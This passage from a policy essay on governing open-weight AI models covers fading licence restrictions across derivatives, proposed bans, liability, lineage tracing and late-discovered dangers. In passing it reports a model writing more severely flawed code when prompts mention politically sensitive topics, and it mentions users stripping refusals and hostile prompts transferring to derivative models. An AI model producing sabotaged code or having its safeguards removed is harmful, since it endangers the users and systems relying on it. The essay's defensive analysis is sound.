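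The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved about every 1.31 generations. An outsider could work out from public records which rules applied to 38% of models after one generation, 26% after six and 9% after seven. Xu and colleagues call seven generations the "governance horizon" because this second share falls below their chosen cutoff of 20% at that point.

Merging models makes the problem slightly worse. Publishers gave permissive licences to 6.6% of merged models that had both restricted and unrestricted parents, compared with 4.5% of those where all the parents whose licences the team could assess were restricted. The age of the models might explain part of the difference.

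For comparison, the team examined Python software packages, starting from those whose licence requires anyone redistributing the code to keep the same terms. On a scale where 1 is most restrictive, average restrictiveness fell to 0.42 after two steps, then levelled off between 0.30 and 0.42. Software packages list the other packages they need in a form that programs can read, whereas a fine-tuned model has no such record unless its publisher adds one.

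Xu and colleagues also simulated rules that a platform could impose. One rule gave any model without a licence the strictest licence among its parents. This made no difference when the platform enforced it for fewer than half of these models, partly because many families had no licence to copy. Another rule required every model to have a licence and treated a model as restricted if it had none to inherit. Enforcing this for half the models moved the horizon from 7 generations to 8.5 on average. Enforcing it for three-quarters moved the horizon to 19.8 on average, though individual simulations at that level ranged from 8 to more than 30.

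The study covers one site at one time and measures documentation, not how people use the models. A restriction may still be legally binding after it disappears from a model's page, and users may widely ignore one that is still listed. The findings matter most for companies that intend to follow the restrictions. They also suggest that a safety warning on the original model's page would soon be missing from the pages of its derivatives, because developers would have to choose to copy it, as they do with restrictions. A platform could avoid this by automatically showing the warning on every known derivative.

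### Does restricting businesses stop criminals?

The United States already has a legal route for limiting business use of public models. Under its rules on foreign information technology, the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's software in 2024 and many Chinese connected-car products in 2025. Just Security argues that the department could similarly bar companies from hosting certain Chinese models. In the interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026), Chris McGuire supports a ban of this kind that would prohibit business transactions but not jail a person who downloads a model at home.

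The usual objection to a ban is that it wouldn't affect criminals. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who thinks a ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. Lawful users would lose a lot. CEPA reports that venture capitalists estimate up to 80% of American AI start-ups depend on such Chinese models. Hugging Face would have lost GLM-5.2, the model it used to investigate a break-in at the company.

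Criminals would also need computers to run K3, and McGuire points out that nearly all the suitable chips come from American companies. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, 64 of them would cost about $4,600 a day. That would put off many amateurs but not a successful gang. The US Justice Department links the hacking group Scattered Spider to more than $100 million in ransom payments. Such a gang could afford the chips but would still have to find a host that didn't check its customers. That need for a host is a good reason to require customer checks, but a poor reason to stop a hospital or start-up from using the model.

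Another reply is that a ban would protect the businesses themselves. A model might write insecure code that ends up in cars or power stations, and McGuire argues that nobody can rule this out by inspecting the weights. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that criminals would ignore the ban, because it isn't aimed at them. But this argument is about whether users can trust a model, so it would not justify restricting a trustworthy model that is very good at making weapons.

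MacCarthy replies that a ban would still act as a deterrent. Governments outlaw guns and copyright infringement even though some people break the law, and a ban would force dangerous models off the main platforms and clouds. This argument is plausible for fraud and ordinary hacking, where fewer attackers means less damage, but less reassuring for biological weapons, where one determined person may be enough. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that closing access alone would push the problem into less visible places. It compares weights to encryption software, which people can copy instantly, rather than to uranium centrifuges, and recommends controlling the hardware instead.

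A narrower option is to let businesses use any model that passes a safety test, wherever it comes from. Under the proposal in Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), officials could withdraw a model from the American market if later tests found a flaw the first ones missed. Lawful copies would be only a small part of the danger, but after a withdrawal companies would have a clear instruction to stop using them.

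### Liability and criminal law

Liability for harm can make a company more careful before anyone gets hurt. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models bear a proportionate share of responsibility for foreseeable harm. It draws on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Lawyers could dispute whether that exemption covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service.

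It may also be unclear whom to sue. Suppose one company publishes a model, a start-up retrains it for biology, an anonymous user removes its refusals, and a criminal runs it on a rented machine. Tse and colleagues think it is unsettled who is responsible in such cases. Under the EU's code of practice, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly alter its capabilities or systemic risk, so the start-up might have duties of its own.

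dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, proposes holding each party responsible for the decisions it controls. It gives the example of American bars, which can lose their licences and in many states are liable if they serve a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. The nearest equivalent might be a host that keeps serving a customer after clear signs of an attack. This seems fairer than making the developer pay for everything, but a developer that ignored an alarming test result should not escape responsibility because someone else committed the final act.

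Liability is a weaker deterrent when the possible damage exceeds what a company owns. A small developer has about as much to lose from a $10 billion claim as from a $100 million one, because either would bankrupt it. Compulsory insurance could help with moderate harms, but it would raise small developers' costs. Unclear liability could also lead platforms to reject harmless models.

Criminal law already covers the worst uses, since breaking into a network is a crime whatever the tool. But it can be slow. Two members of Scattered Spider were sentenced by a British court in July 2026, to five and a half years each, for a 2024 breach of London's transport authority. Prison stops an offender from attacking again and may deter others, but punishing someone after an epidemic would be far too late. Uren also cites a researcher who finds teenage hackers hard to deter because they think little about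 the future.

A government could go further and make it a crime to possess a banned model. Such a law might apply to safety researchers, or to a company that did not know where its model came from. Targeting only people who knowingly distribute a dangerous model for harmful purposes would reduce that risk, but prosecutors would have to prove what those people knew and intended.

### Tracing copies and strengthening defences

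When a developer finds a flaw in a published model, models derived from it may share the flaw. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that hostile prompts designed for a base model work better on its descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models. Anyone warning users therefore needs to know which models were derived from the flawed one.

The paper's method compares the probabilities that models assign to fine-tuning text, which can suggest which model came first. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to the text it trained on, and a model built from it should inherit some of that increase. An earlier method had to examine the weights, so it can't be used when a company offers a derivative only through an API.

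Developers can also hide a watermark in the weights before release. Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat both watermarks and lineage tests with some effort. Tracing therefore works best for honest publishers with poor records, and can sometimes help investigators after an attack. It places little burden on lawful users, though it may reveal which model a company uses when the company wanted to keep that secret.

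Stronger defences are the only measure that does not require finding the copies. A fix for a software flaw protects every user who installs it against K3, GLM-5.3 and human hackers. Open models can help defenders. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in to its systems in hours instead of days. But the volume of fixes can be hard to handle. In July 2026, Linux kernel maintainers disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, which Uren thinks were probably found with AI. Every organisation that runs Linux then had to work out which ones mattered and install the updates.

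Defences against biological threats include screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling protective equipment. These take time to build and mostly need public money, so governments should start work on them before a dangerous model appears.

### When a developer discovers the danger late

If a developer learns after publishing a model that a new fine-tuning method makes the model far more dangerous than tests had shown, the developer should repeat the result on the published weights and stop offering the official download while it checks. It should privately warn government testers, such as CAISI and the UK's AISI, before it is certain, since a false alarm would take up only a few days of their time. It should report the danger even if no one has been harmed yet, though the law may not require this because legal reporting duties mostly concern incidents.

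The developer should next tell the people who can reduce the harm. For hacking, these are the maintainers of the software the model can attack, and for biology, public-health agencies and companies that make DNA. The developer should also contact the main download platforms, the largest hosts and the publishers of the most popular derivatives, and warn other developers if the same method might work on their models.

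Software security offers a partial guide to when a developer should disclose a danger in a model it has released. When someone privately reports a flaw in Drupal, its security team keeps the flaw secret while preparing a fix, then publishes the fix and tells every site owner to upgrade. A developer can't fix copies of its weights that others have downloaded, so it should keep details private only while defenders are using the time. If the model helps with hacking, that may mean waiting some weeks for patches. If the risk is biological, the developer should probably never publish the method, but it should announce the danger once the main sites hosting the model have had a chance to act. The announcement will attract some attackers, but without it lawful users will keep running and sharing the model.

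The public notice should include:

- the affected versions, including compressed copies and known derivatives
- the kind of harm and how far the earlier tests underestimated it
- what users and hosts should do, and whether a safer replacement exists
- when the developer will next report

The developer does not know who most of its users are, so before release it should set up a mailing list and a standard place for warnings. Those warnings should leave out the training recipe, the prompts and any unpatched flaws. After release, the developer can look for signs of misuse in public derivatives of the model and, as Tse and colleagues suggest, in attempts to abuse similar hosted models.

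The developer should also pause its next release until it knows why the tests missed the danger. It should retest its other published models, especially those with the same base model, and let outsiders try the new method on any model it plans to publish. In the invented biology example, the threshold for alarm was 56% for an open-weight model because the developer allowed 12 points for fine-tuning. If the new method adds 25 points instead, the threshold falls to 43%. That correction covers only the known method, so the developer should widen the margin further if it cannot explain why its testers missed the method.
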